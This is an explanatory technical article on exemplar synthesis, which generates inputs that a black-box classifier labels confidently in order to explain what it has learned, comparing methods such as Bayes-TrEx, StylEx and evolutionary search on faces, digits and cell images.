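# Exemplar synthesis: explaining a black-box classifier with generated examples

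## What an exemplar is and what a black box allows

Exemplar synthesis is a method for explaining a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. It generates new inputs, called exemplars, that the classifier assigns to a chosen class with high confidence. People study the exemplars to work out what the classifier has learned about that class. The method is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people. Early versions needed access to the model's internals. *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI* (Barbalau, Cosma and colleagues, 2020) showed that the search for exemplars can run on the model's outputs alone, and tested this on photographs of faces, film reviews and census records.

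### Classifiers and black boxes

A classifier is a function C that takes an input x from the set D of all possible inputs and returns n non-negative numbers, one for each class, that add up to one. These numbers are usually read as probabilities, and the largest as the classifier's confidence in its answer. One classifier in the 2020 experiments takes a small greyscale photograph of a face and returns seven numbers, one per emotion. If the number for "surprised" is 0.96, the classifier labels the face surprised with 96% confidence. Here D contains every possible grid of grey values, not just faces, so C also returns seven numbers that add up to one for a picture of a shoe or of television static.

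A neural network computes these numbers from its weights, the numerical settings fixed by training. Someone who has the weights can also read the activations (the intermediate values inside the network) and compute gradients, which show how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower a chosen output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes black-box access as being able only to query the system and observe its outputs, without seeing its internals, training data or the developer's documentation. Barbalau and colleagues work under the same restriction, and their method uses only the input format and the model's predictions. The method is therefore model-agnostic, meaning that it works on any model that accepts inputs and returns outputs. For example, their census classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, which has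 no useful gradients.

Writers on AI auditing disagree about how much an outsider can learn from queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum any auditor should have, partly because the answers to queries necessarily reflect how the system would behave in practice. The paper on insufficient access emphasizes what an auditor loses without the model's weights, which allow stronger attacks and more thorough interpretation. Both points apply to exemplars. If C gives a generated face 0.96 for "surprised", that score is a fact about C, but it would be an inference to conclude from a handful of such faces that C has learned to detect open mouths, and query access doesn't make that inference safe.

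### Generators and latent codes

Most of D is static, so an unrestricted search of D will mostly find static, some of which the classifier may accept with great confidence. Exemplar synthesis therefore searches the outputs of a second model, the generator G, which has learned from data to produce plausible samples. The generator turns a short vector of numbers, the latent code z, into a face, a sentence or a row of a table. In the 2020 experiments, the code for a census record has 4 numbers and the code for a film review has 128. The prior is the distribution of the generator's output when codes are drawn at random, without guidance from the classifier.

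A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses each training sample into a small region of code space, and a decoder, which rebuilds the sample from a code in that region. Training also pulls the codes towards a standard bell-curve distribution, so that one can draw a new code from that distribution and decode it into a new sample. VAE images tend to be blurry because the decoder's best output where the codes of different training images overlap is an average of those images (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025).

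A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained in competition. The generator turns random codes into samples, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those samples from real ones. GANs can produce high-quality images, but the competition makes training notoriously unstable.

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to real data. It generates a sample by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many steps. The starting noise serves as the latent code, but it is as large as the sample itself. A GAN's code often has only 100 numbers, according to *Generative AI in Depth* (2025). For a colour image 256 pixels square, the diffusion model's noise has 196,608, so a search over it involves far more dimensions.

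### Exemplars among other explanations

An exemplar need not be synthetic, and many methods pick representative cases from the training data instead. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys methods that use real examples and deliberately excludes generated ones, for two reasons. Generated images and other high-dimensional samples often look implausible, and people need realistic examples to interpret them. A generator also adds a second model to explain the first, which makes the explanation harder to accept. I think the second objection is harder to answer, if only because even with a better generator, whatever appears in a synthetic exemplar may come from either the classifier or the generator.

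Exemplars of this kind are global explanations, meaning that they explain a class as a whole. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as why a classifier labelled one patient's scan as it did. Heat maps, also known as saliency maps, are local because they mark the pixels of a given image according to how strongly each affects the score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the same gradient both to generate an image that represents a class and to mark the pixels that mattered in a single photograph.

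Counterfactuals are local too. Poché and colleagues define a counterfactual as the input closest to a given case for which the model makes a different prediction. The definition requires closeness because almost any image from another class would change the decision. Counterfactuals can also help where heat maps offer little. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses them for scans that a classifier has labelled tumour-free, because such a scan has no tumour for a map to locate. A generated input that is close to a given case but falls into another class is a counter-exemplar, whereas an exemplar for a whole class is not tied to any given case.

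The different kinds of explanation work well together, since a search for examples can find an error that a saliency map then explains. In *Bayes-TrEx*, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier for CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of simple solids. Their search generated a scene of cylinders and cubes that the classifier was 97.1% confident contained one sphere. A saliency map for that scene then highlighted a small red cylinder, and removing the cylinder lowered the confidence to 0.1%.

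### From activation maximization to the 2020 framework

Generating an input to order goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), who wanted to know what a single unit deep inside a network responds to. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, they treated this as an optimisation problem. With the weights fixed, they searched for the input x, of a fixed overall magnitude, that makes the unit's activation as high as possible. Their procedure, activation maximization, starts from random pixels and repeatedly moves them a little in the direction of the gradient until the activation stops rising. The alternative is to look up the training images that excite the unit most, but this requires deciding how many to keep and working out what they have in common. On handwritten digits, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised the researchers because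 the activation of a unit in such a network is not guaranteed to have a single peak.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the technique to the class outputs of a network that had learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million photographs. They looked for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the network's score for class c and the second term, with weight λ, penalises extreme pixel values. The results are recognisable but crowd different aspects of a class into one picture, and they do not look like photographs.

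Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, got much more realistic images by putting a generator in front of the classifier and adjusting the generator's input code rather than the pixels. The gradient runs from the chosen neuron back through the classifier, the image and the generator to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed.

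This raises the question of whether the pictures portray the classifier or the generator. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered images. For the first classifier they cut the images into quarters and reassembled them in random order, for the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. They used the same generator with all three. The exemplars for the altered classes came out cut up, miscoloured or blurred, while those for the ordinary classes often had normal structure, colour and sharpness, so the generator alone did not determine how the exemplars looked. The result is weaker evidence for classifiers of other designs, because all three shared the architecture of CaffeNet, the network whose internal features the generator had learned to turn back into images. Image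 quality fell when the researchers moved to networks built differently.

They also generated clips for a network that labels human activities in video, and these clips jumped from frame to frame without continuity. When they shuffled the frames of a real video to check whether order mattered, the network's decision did not change substantially.

All of this work needs gradients, and therefore the weights. Barbalau and colleagues kept the generator and dropped the gradients. Given a classifier C, a generator G and a chosen output y, which is a list of n target probabilities, their framework looks for a code z such that C(G(z)) is close to y. Formally, it minimises over z

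Σᵢ (C(G(z))ᵢ − yᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the n classes. To get a surprised face, one sets y to 1 for "surprised" and 0 for the other six emotions. G turns a candidate code into a face, C turns the face into seven numbers, and the sum measures how far those numbers are from the target. A face that gets 0.7 for surprise and 0.3 for fear scores 0.18. One that gets 0.96 and 0.04 scores 0.0032, and is much the better candidate. An evolutionary algorithm, which mutates codes at random and keeps the best, needs no information beyond this score.

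Booth and colleagues proposed a similar method in the same year. They also pass a code through a generator and compare the classifier's output with a target, but they sample from all the codes that fit, favouring those that are likely under the prior. Their sampler used gradients for digits and clothing, but took random steps for the CLEVR scenes because the rendering software does not provide gradients. The 2020 framework was therefore not the only one to use gradient-free search.

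### Why generate examples at all

Real examples are plausible by definition, but often only the developer can use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of the companies that build large general-purpose models, found that training data was among the topics they disclosed least. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index had also changed its indicators and added companies. Medical devices are also poorly documented. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. More than half had no reported training sample size, and 660 had no information on demographic representation.

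An outsider could still collect other real inputs and submit those, but the behaviour of interest may be too rare to turn up. Booth and colleagues searched the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for images where the classifier gave each of two digits a confidence of 40% to 60%. They found 12, covering 10 of the 45 possible pairs of digits, while their generated images covered 38 pairs. Confident errors were also scarce. Of 84 apparent ones, 60 were digits mislabelled in the dataset. The classifier did not confidently misclassify any of 15,000 CLEVR test images as containing two cylinders, but their method generated some images that it did.

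The count of 38 pairs is based on images from a VAE. With a GAN, which makes sharper images, the search rarely found any that left the classifier uncertain, and a further experiment led the researchers to conclude that the classifier is seldom uncertain about sharp, realistic digits. Synthesis can therefore reveal behaviour that a test set misses, but some of that behaviour may occur only on the kind of image the generator makes.

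Nguyen and colleagues give another reason to synthesise exemplars, which applies even when real data is plentiful. A photograph of a lawn mower usually has grass in it, so a high score does not show whether the classifier responds to the mower or to the grass. If an image synthesised from scratch to maximise the "lawn mower" output also contains grass, that is better evidence that the grass matters. It is not proof, because a generator trained only on images of mowers on lawns may add grass even if the classifier does not respond to it.

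The steps of exemplar synthesis follow from the formula. One first chooses the output y, which determines the question one can answer with the exemplars, and then the generator G, which limits what they can look like. Next, one searches for z, which requires querying the model. After the search, one interprets the exemplars and then tests that interpretation against the model's behaviour on other inputs.

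## Choosing the output to ask the model for

In the example of the surprised face, the target y is near-certainty in one class, but a target can also be divided among several classes. If y is 0.5 for "surprised" and 0.5 for "afraid", the search is for faces on the border between the two, which may show what makes the classifier choose one over the other. Mixtures such as 0.8 and 0.2 can be used to follow the change from one class to the other. The target can also be certainty in a class that was absent from the generator's training data. If that search succeeds, it may have found an image that the classifier gets wrong.

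Barbalau and colleagues say their framework suits both single classes and combinations of classes, but they published exemplars only for single classes. Most of the evidence on other kinds of target comes from Bayes-TrEx, a sampling method by Booth and colleagues.

### Turning a confidence goal into a threshold

Barbalau and colleagues aim for exemplars that the classifier labels with more than 95% confidence, but their algorithm stops when the loss L, the sum of squared differences from the target, falls below a threshold.

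The census classifier has two classes, so a confidence of 95% in one leaves 5% for the other, and the loss is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. With seven emotions, the loss depends on how the remaining 5% is divided. If it all goes to one other emotion, the loss is again 0.005. If it is spread evenly over the other six, the loss is 0.05² + 6 × (0.05/6)², or about 0.0029. In general, with n classes and a confidence of 1 − ε in the chosen class, the loss lies between ε² × n/(n − 1) and 2ε².

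No single threshold on the loss is therefore equivalent to 95% confidence when there are seven classes. A threshold of 0.005 accepts some faces with only 93.5% confidence. A threshold of 0.0029 guarantees 95%, but it excludes faces below 96.2% if all the remaining probability is on fear. The loss can also rank two faces in the wrong order. A 94% face with the remaining probability spread evenly has a loss of 0.0042, which is lower than that of a 95% face with the remaining probability all on fear. These differences are small, and one can avoid them by searching on the loss but checking the confidence itself before accepting an exemplar.

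The same threshold can apply to ties. If the target is 0.5 for each of two classes and no other class receives any probability, a loss of 0.005 corresponds to a split of 55% to 45%.

### If the interface returns only a label

All of this assumes that the interface returns the scores. If it returns only the winning class, one has to treat the prediction as 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. The loss for a single-class target is then either 0 or 2, so the search can't distinguish a near miss from a candidate that is far off. One also can't ask for near-certainty, because the search stops at the first face labeled "surprised", even if the hidden score is barely above 14%. With seven classes, a score just over one seventh can win.

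Inputs on which two classes tie are easier to find from labels alone, because the label changes at the border between the classes. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) mix the latent code of an image from one class with a code from a rival class and look for the smallest share of the rival at which the label flips. They use binary search, which halves the interval at each step, so ten model calls locate the flip to within about a thousandth of the distance. This search needs only labels, although they use confidences to pick the rivals and screen the starting images. A flip shows that the two leading classes have about the same score, but with ten classes that could be 20% each rather than nearly 50%.

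A search can also easily find ties that reveal very little about the classifier. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 small colour photographs that their networks classified correctly and searched the pixel space around each one for mutually perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary was as close as possible. For a network with ordinary training, the changes needed to reach the boundary became visible only beyond the fiftieth direction. Someone who searched pixels for a tie between "dog" and "cat" could therefore start from almost any photograph of a dog and end with a picture that looks the same. That picture would show that the boundary is close, but little about how the classifier distinguishes dogs from cats.

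### Sampling from everything that gives the chosen output

Booth and colleagues deal with this by asking for inputs that are likely as well as inputs that produce the right output. In the notation used so far, they want to draw x from the posterior distribution

p(x | C(x) = y) ∝ p(x) · p(C(x) = y | x)

The first factor is the probability of x under a chosen distribution of data. The second is 1 if the classifier returns exactly y for x, and 0 otherwise. The posterior therefore includes every input with the requested output and gives more probability to the common ones. The loss of Barbalau and colleagues has no equivalent of the first factor, so a typical face and a very unusual one get the same loss if the classifier gives both the same scores.

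Booth and colleagues name two obstacles to sampling from this posterior. The first is that x has too many dimensions, which they solve for images by searching over the generator's code z, as described above. The second is that the inputs with exactly the requested output, known as a level set, usually make up a tiny part of the space. A randomly chosen image has practically no chance of scoring exactly 0.5. Their samplers use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which builds up a sample by moving repeatedly from one candidate to another according to how probable each is. The posterior is zero everywhere outside the level set, so its value there doesn't show whether a step has moved the sampler closer to the set.

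Their solution is to widen the level set. They add an artificial noisy reading uᵢ of each score, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the true score:

uᵢ | x ~ N(C(x)ᵢ, σ²)

They then condition on the readings being equal to y, and no longer on the scores themselves. They set σ to 0.05 in all experiments. A smaller σ brings the samples closer to the exact target but makes them harder to find, and as σ approaches 0 the widened posterior approaches the original one. Written out for latent codes, it is

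p(z | u = y) ∝ p(z) · exp(−Σᵢ (C(G(z))ᵢ − yᵢ)² / 2σ²)

The sum in the exponent is the loss L from the 2020 framework. With σ at 0.05, the divisor 2σ² is 0.005, so a candidate with a loss of 0.005 gets e⁻¹, or 37%, of the weight of a perfect match with an equally likely code. Both methods score the output in the same way, but Barbalau and colleagues use the score as a cut-off, while Bayes-TrEx gives more weight to candidates that are closer to the target output and more plausible.

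One reading per class becomes unwieldy when there are many classes, so Booth and colleagues use shorter formulas for the two most common targets. To ask for confidence in class i, they keep only the reading for that class and set it to 1:

u | x ~ N(C(x)ᵢ, σ²), u = 1

A candidate at 95% then gets 61% of the weight of one at 100%, a candidate at 90% gets 14%, and a candidate at 80% gets 0.03%. The prior can still reverse the order of close candidates. With the standard normal prior, a candidate at 90% ranks above one at 100% if the squared length of its code is smaller by more than 4.

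To ask for a tie between classes i and j, they use two readings:

u₁ | x ~ N(|C(x)ᵢ − C(x)ⱼ|, σ₁²), u₁ = 0

u₂ | x ~ N(min(C(x)ᵢ, C(x)ⱼ) − max C(x)ₖ, σ₂²), u₂ = 0.5

where k runs over all the other classes. The first reading draws the two scores together, and the second pushes both well above every rival. An image with scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 satisfies the first perfectly but reaches only 0.35 on the second. Without the second reading, an image on which ten classes all scored 0.1 would count as a perfect tie between any two of them.

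Booth and colleagues use two samplers, and only one of them works on a black box. For the CLEVR scenes they use random-walk Metropolis, which proposes a random change, such as a new position or colour for an object, and accepts or rejects it by comparing the posterior before and after. This needs only the classifier's scores. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing, shoes and bags), they use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the posterior, so it needs gradients through both the classifier and the generator. Their results on digits and clothing therefore show what such targets can reveal, but not that someone with query access alone could have found the same images.

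The samplers mostly hit their targets. For the digit 4, the mean confidence was 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The random walk was less reliable, at least for scenes with two blue spheres, where the mean was 0.89 and the standard deviation was 0.25. It drew 500 samples for each CLEVR target, which takes about half an hour at 3.75 seconds per sample.

### Ties and mixtures

Generated examples have the largest advantage over a test set for ties. Bayes-TrEx found ties for 38 pairs of digits, compared with 10 in the test set, and for 28 pairs of Fashion-MNIST classes, compared with 12. If anything, these counts understate the advantage, because a test image counted as ambiguous if both scores were between 40% and 60%, while the generated ties between 1 and 7 had mean scores of 49% each and standard deviations of two or three points. The sampler found no ties for some pairs, such as 0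 and 7, which look very different.

Targets that mix classes can show which features the classifier trades against each other. When Booth and colleagues shifted the target probability from 8 to 9 in steps of 0.1, the lower loop of the digit generally shrank to a stroke, as expected. When they shifted it from T-shirt to trousers, two distinct legs appeared even at 90% T-shirt, and most of the mixtures had short sleeves at the top and two legs at the bottom. This suggests that the classifier relies on sleeves to recognize T-shirts and legs to recognize trousers. When they spread the target evenly over all ten digits, the generated images were blurry.

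An image that a classifier scores equally for two classes is not necessarily hard in itself, and people may not find it ambiguous. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model and gradients to generate digits on the borders of several classifiers. They gave some images a target of 50% for each of two digits. For others, they steered one classifier towards a 3, say, and at the same time a second classifier towards a 7. They then showed almost 20,000 of the images to 246 people. People often disagreed about them, and their answers usually fell on one or both of the intended digits. But for a classifier of the VGG design, the rank correlation between its uncertainty about an image and people's uncertainty was only 0.08. It rose to 0.74 after the researchers trained the classifier further on people's answers. The 0.08 may be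 low partly because every image came from near some classifier's border, which leaves less variation to correlate.

### Certainty in a class the generator never saw

Both groups asked for a class that they had left out of the generator's training data, but they drew opposite conclusions. Barbalau and colleagues trained a VAE on every emotion except "surprised" and still obtained faces that the classifier confidently labelled surprised. They did the same with "happy". They judged the faces realistic and representative and concluded that their framework generalises to unseen classes. Booth and colleagues left one digit out of a GAN's training data and treated the confident exemplars of that digit as errors. The supposed 0s were actually 6s, the supposed 1s were 8s, and the supposed 2s were 0s.

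Both readings can be right, because leaving out a class doesn't guarantee that the generator can't produce it. A frightened face may have wide eyes and an open mouth, so a generator that has learned fear may produce a face that people would call surprised. This is less likely with digits, though a thin enough 8 is hard to tell from a 1. One has to look at each exemplar to decide which reading applies. It is a confident error if people would disagree with the classifier, but if they would agree, the generator can produce the class that was left out.

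CLEVR removes the doubt because each scene's description lists every object. Booth and colleagues excluded cubes from the scenes and found one that the classifier was 93.5% confident contained exactly one cube. When they removed a shiny red cylinder, the confidence fell to 29.0%. They also replaced the cubes with cones, a shape absent from the classifier's training data, and found a scene that it was 98.5% confident contained one cube. Some of the clothing errors were less excusable than misclassifying a thin 8, such as classifying chunky shoes as bags.

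### A better model that did worse when confident

Researchers can also use high-confidence exemplars to compare two models. Booth and colleagues trained one classifier on photographs of house numbers and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where it was right 61% of the time. A second classifier, trained with domain adaptation, also received unlabelled MNIST digits during training and was right 71% of the time. The researchers then generated MNIST-like digits that each classifier was confident about and labelled ten per class by hand. On these, the adapted classifier did worse, with 72% correct compared with 80% for the first classifier.

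| Requested digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adaptation | 10 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 80 |
| With adaptation | 9 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 72 |

Booth and colleagues took this as a sign that adaptation had made the classifier more overconfident. With only 100 images per model, the 8-point gap is quite uncertain. If p is the share correct for one digit and one model, the variance of that share is about p(1 − p)/9. Adding the variances for all ten digits and both models, dividing by 10² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.9 points, and so a 95% interval from about −2 to 18 points. Ignoring the digits and treating each set as 100 independent draws widens the interval to between −4 and 20 points. Both intervals include zero, and the true uncertainty is probably larger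 because successive samples from a Markov chain tend to resemble each other.

Six of the eight points come from the digit 1. Without it, the models score 82% and 80%. The images that the adapted classifier confidently labeled as 1s were actually 0s. If the two models were equally accurate on their confident 1s, a difference as large as 6 against 0 would occur about once in a hundred times. But this is the largest of ten differences, so it is more likely to be partly luck. The images therefore support a specific suspicion about 1s better than a general claim about adaptation. They also suggest that both models are overconfident on this kind of image, because predictions made with near certainty should be right far more than 80% of the time.

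### When the search finds nothing

A failed search doesn't show whether no plausible input produces the requested output or the search missed the ones that do. Booth and colleagues faced this problem with the GAN that yielded almost no ambiguous digits. Either the GAN made sampling inefficient, or the classifier was rarely undecided about sharp, realistic images.

To find out, they trained a new classifier to split its confidence evenly between two digits. It had to give an image of a 0 50% for 0 and 50% for 1, an image of a 1 50% for 1 and 50% for 2, and so on, with 9 paired with 0. They kept the same GAN and searched for ties in all ten pairs. Every search succeeded, so they concluded that the original classifier had caused the earlier failures.

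The control shows that the sampler can work with the GAN, but it is an easy test. For the new classifier, every ordinary 0 is a tie between 0 and 1, so the sampler hardly has to search. The original classifier's ties may occupy only a thin strip of the code space, and the control doesn't show that the sampler would find one. A harder test would use a classifier that produces this tie for only a small, known share of the GAN's images.

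The strip probably exists, because small changes to a GAN's code change the image gradually, and a neural network's scores change gradually with the image, so any path from a 3 to an 8 must cross a point where the label flips. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) searched along such paths with Mimicry, a tool that mixes the codes of two GAN images and uses only the classifier's scores. With up to 15,000 model calls per image, they found MNIST images close to an even split. They used a different classifier and GAN from Booth and colleagues, so this doesn't refute the earlier conclusion. Mimicry also looks for ties anywhere, while Bayes-TrEx samples them according to how likely they are under the prior. A search aimed at the border can therefore find sharp digits that leave a classifier undecided even if such digits are rare, as Booth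 and colleagues concluded.

Booth and colleagues also found no ambiguous CLEVR scenes. They suggested that the classifier, which is right only about 60% of the time, is overconfident. That may well be true, but their control used digits and the gradient-based sampler, so it can't rule out that the random walk missed the ambiguous scenes.

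## Choosing the generator that makes the candidates

A search for inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence can be done without a generator. An evolutionary algorithm can mutate an image's pixels directly and keep the versions the classifier scores highest. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) did this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They had hoped for recognisable pictures but got mostly static and abstract patterns. Two years later, all three helped to put a generator in front of the classifier.

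### Near-certainty about static

The first classifier tested was LeNet, a small network with an error rate of 0.94% on MNIST digits. Each candidate started as a 28 × 28 grid of random grey values. Within 50 generations, every run had produced images that LeNet labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence, and none of them looked like a digit. AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 ImageNet classes, was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across classes was 21.59%, although the images for 45 classes reached 99% or more.

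The researchers then replaced the list of pixels with an encoding that tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. They evolved a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. This encoding can also produce recognisable objects, as people on the website Picbreeder had already shown by breeding pictures with it. But when the researchers used AlexNet's scores to select images, most of the results were patterns that nobody would recognise without the label. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in the results was 88.11%, about the same as for natural photographs.

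They favour the explanation that a classifier learns only the borders between classes. In a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, the region on the "starfish" side of those borders may be far larger than the part that contains photographs of starfish. An image deep inside the region can therefore score highly without resembling any of them. The classifier estimates the probability of a class given an image, but not how likely the image itself is. A generator compensates because it mostly produces samples that resemble its training data. Barbalau and colleagues cite the fooling images as a reason for using one.

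The fooling images are still evidence about the classifier. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. When the researchers erased some of the repeated elements, AlexNet's confidence often fell a little, which suggests that it responded to parts of objects more than to their arrangement. But the stitching only makes sense to someone who knows the label, and most of the static reveals nothing. The encoding also determined much of the outcome. The same classifier led to static with one encoding and to patterns with the other, so the pattern-making network is already a weak prior.

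Retraining the classifier to reject such images is not a reliable alternative, even for someone with access to it. Nguyen and colleagues gave LeNet an eleventh class for fooling images and repeated the process 15 times, but evolution still found new ones that LeNet classified with 99.99% confidence. For AlexNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the new class, so it had partly learned to recognise the encoding.

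### What a strong prior hides

The search covers only images that the generator can produce. If the classifier responds most strongly to something the generator cannot produce, the exemplars will not contain it, and readers will not be able to tell from them that it is missing. A strong prior therefore makes exemplars readable but hides some of what the classifier responds to.

*Explaining in Style* (2021) shows how much a generator can hide. Its method, StylEx, takes an image and changes up to ten of a GAN's internal settings, each of which controls some visual attribute, to see whether the classifier's decision flips. The researchers compared a standard GAN, trained on images alone, with one whose training also involved the classifier. On 1,000 randomly chosen images, the decision flipped this often:

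| Classifier | Standard generator | Generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Wild cat species | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Healthy or diseased retinas | 0% | 100% |

The standard generator works almost as well for faces, presumably because any good face generator can draw glasses and grey hair. It fails completely for retinal photographs, where the signs of disease are small, because it produced only healthy retinas. The classifier's test accuracy was at least 95%, but a search for "diseased" exemplars with this generator would probably fail, and one might wrongly conclude that the classifier had not learned what disease looks like.

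### The facial-expression experiments

Barbalau and colleagues tried different generators on FER 2013, a set of greyscale face images labelled with seven emotions. It has 28,709 training images, plus 3,589 each for validation and testing, and the faces vary in lighting, pose, age, gender and race. The black box was VGG-16, a standard image network. It classified 67.4% of the test images correctly, so some of its confident predictions about generated faces are likely to be wrong too.

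They used a VAE and a Progressive GAN, which starts training on tiny images and gradually increases the resolution. They used both in the experiment where the generator and classifier had the same training data, but only the VAE in the other two, where the generator had different training data or had seen no faces from the target class. For each combination, they published four "surprised" and four "happy" exemplars from their evolutionary search, and the same number of each from gradient descent through the classifier and the generator.

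With shared training data, the GAN produced sharp, realistic faces under both searches, although one "happy" face from gradient descent looked neutral. The VAE also produced realistic faces under the evolutionary search, but two of the four "surprised" faces from gradient descent did not look real. With different training data, the evolutionary exemplars were still realistic and representative, while one "surprised" face from gradient descent was hard to interpret. The results were similar when the VAE had never seen the target class.

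The experiment with different training data matters most to an outsider, who will rarely have the developer's images. It supports the claim that the method doesn't need those images, but the published evidence is eight evolutionary exemplars from one VAE. The generator's images also seem to have come from FER 2013, so they would have had the same size, cropping and labelling as the classifier's. An outsider who has to collect faces from another source has a harder problem.

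The researchers judged realism by eye, on exemplars they had selected themselves. They could have added a measure such as the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two sets are more alike. Booth and colleagues reported distances of 72.33 for their MNIST VAE and 11.83 for their MNIST GAN. Such a measure lets readers check a claim about image quality, though it doesn't show whether a face looks surprised.

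Judging exemplars by how representative they look can also count against the most useful ones. Barbalau and colleagues treated the neutral-looking "happy" face as a failure of gradient descent. But if the classifier was more than 95% confident that the face was happy, the search met their target, and the face may reveal more about the classifier than a broad smile would. The search failed only if the confidence was lower. Researchers should therefore publish the classifier's confidence with every exemplar.

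### A GAN trained on other faces

In the main article, Barbalau and colleagues write that the GAN does not seem to produce realistic examples unless it shares the classifier's training data. Their supplement describes an exception, a Progressive GAN already trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-quality photographs of celebrities. They resized its 512 × 512 colour images and converted them to greyscale before submitting them to the same emotion classifier, and obtained realistic exemplars for "happy" and "neutral".

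These results are compatible if the first GAN failed because of its training rather than because its data differed from the classifier's. GANs are hard to train, and setting aside part of FER 2013 for the classifier would leave fewer images for the generator. The CelebA-HQ model was finished before the experiment began and could generate convincing faces. The article gives too little detail about the failed GAN to confirm this explanation, but the supplement refutes the general claim that a GAN needs the classifier's training data.

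The refutation covers only two easy classes, though. Celebrities in photographs mostly smile or look neutral, so the GAN probably produces many such faces without steering. The supplement shows no faces for fear or disgust, and none for "surprised", even though the main article uses that class throughout. A generator trained on celebrities may rarely produce those expressions.

The conversion also means that the classifier never receives the picture the reader sees. A reader might think the classifier uses the colour of the lips or a fine wrinkle in the large image, when the conversion has removed that detail. Printing the small greyscale version beside the original would prevent this mistake.

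### A test for the withheld class

Barbalau and colleagues concluded that exemplars of a withheld class show generalisation, but Booth and colleagues concluded that they show misclassification. Which interpretation is right depends on whether people agree with the classifier. People have to judge the faces without knowing which emotion the search targeted, because a label changes what they see, as it did with the stitching on the "baseball".

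One could mix exemplars from the generator that never saw surprised faces, exemplars from one that saw all seven emotions, and real photographs labelled "surprised". People would then label each face with one of the seven emotions or "can't tell". If they call the first group surprised about as often as the real photographs, the generator has generalised. If they mostly call it afraid, the classifier is making confident errors. Many "can't tell" answers would suggest that the search has reached codes that the generator no longer turns into proper faces, making the exemplars closer to fooling images. The real photographs are needed for comparison because people disagree about those too. With a hundred faces per group, the percentage given each label would have a margin of error of about ten points.

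"Happy" would be a harder class for this test than "surprised", because a frightened face can pass for a surprised one, but none of the other six emotions normally involves a broad smile. If people still recognised the exemplars as happy, that would be better evidence of generalisation, provided the generator's training data contained no smiling faces under another label.

### Generators trained for one classifier

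StylEx solves the retina problem by involving the classifier in two ways. It gives the generator the classifier's scores for each training image, and it adds a penalty for changing those scores when the generator reconstructs the image. If x is the original and x′ the reconstruction, the penalty is

D_KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x))

which measures how far the two sets of class probabilities are apart and is zero when they are the same. A reconstruction that omits the signs of disease changes the scores and incurs a penalty, so the generator learns to include them.

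In *DiffEx*, Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to microscope images of cells, with a diffusion model in place of the GAN. An encoder compresses each image into a code, and the diffusion model rebuilds the image from that code and the classifier's score. The researchers then look for directions in the code space that change images in distinct ways, and rank these directions by their effect on the classifier.

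They tried this on breast-cancer cells, some of them treated with the toxic compound latrunculin B. One direction towards "treated" removed the cytoplasm (the material around the nucleus) and left a single nucleus. Another removed most of the cytoplasm but kept more of the nuclei. A third crowded the nuclei together and dimmed the red channel, which marks the protein actin. In a second set of images, the drug nocodazole had scattered the Golgi apparatus, a structure that processes proteins. Every direction they found in those images reproduced this one known effect.

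This approach is less general because each new classifier needs a new generator, and training one with the penalty requires gradients through the classifier, which query access doesn't provide. Someone with only query access could still supply the scores as an input and leave out the penalty, but StylEx's comparison removes both at once, so it doesn't show how well the scores would work alone.

A generator trained to preserve scores might also do so by leaving traces in the images that people can't see. Bourou and colleagues report that the classifier correctly labels 95% to 100% of their generated images, and take this as a sign that there are no such traces. But the training rewarded this agreement, so we would expect it with or without such traces. A better check would be to score the images with a second classifier that wasn't used to train the generator.

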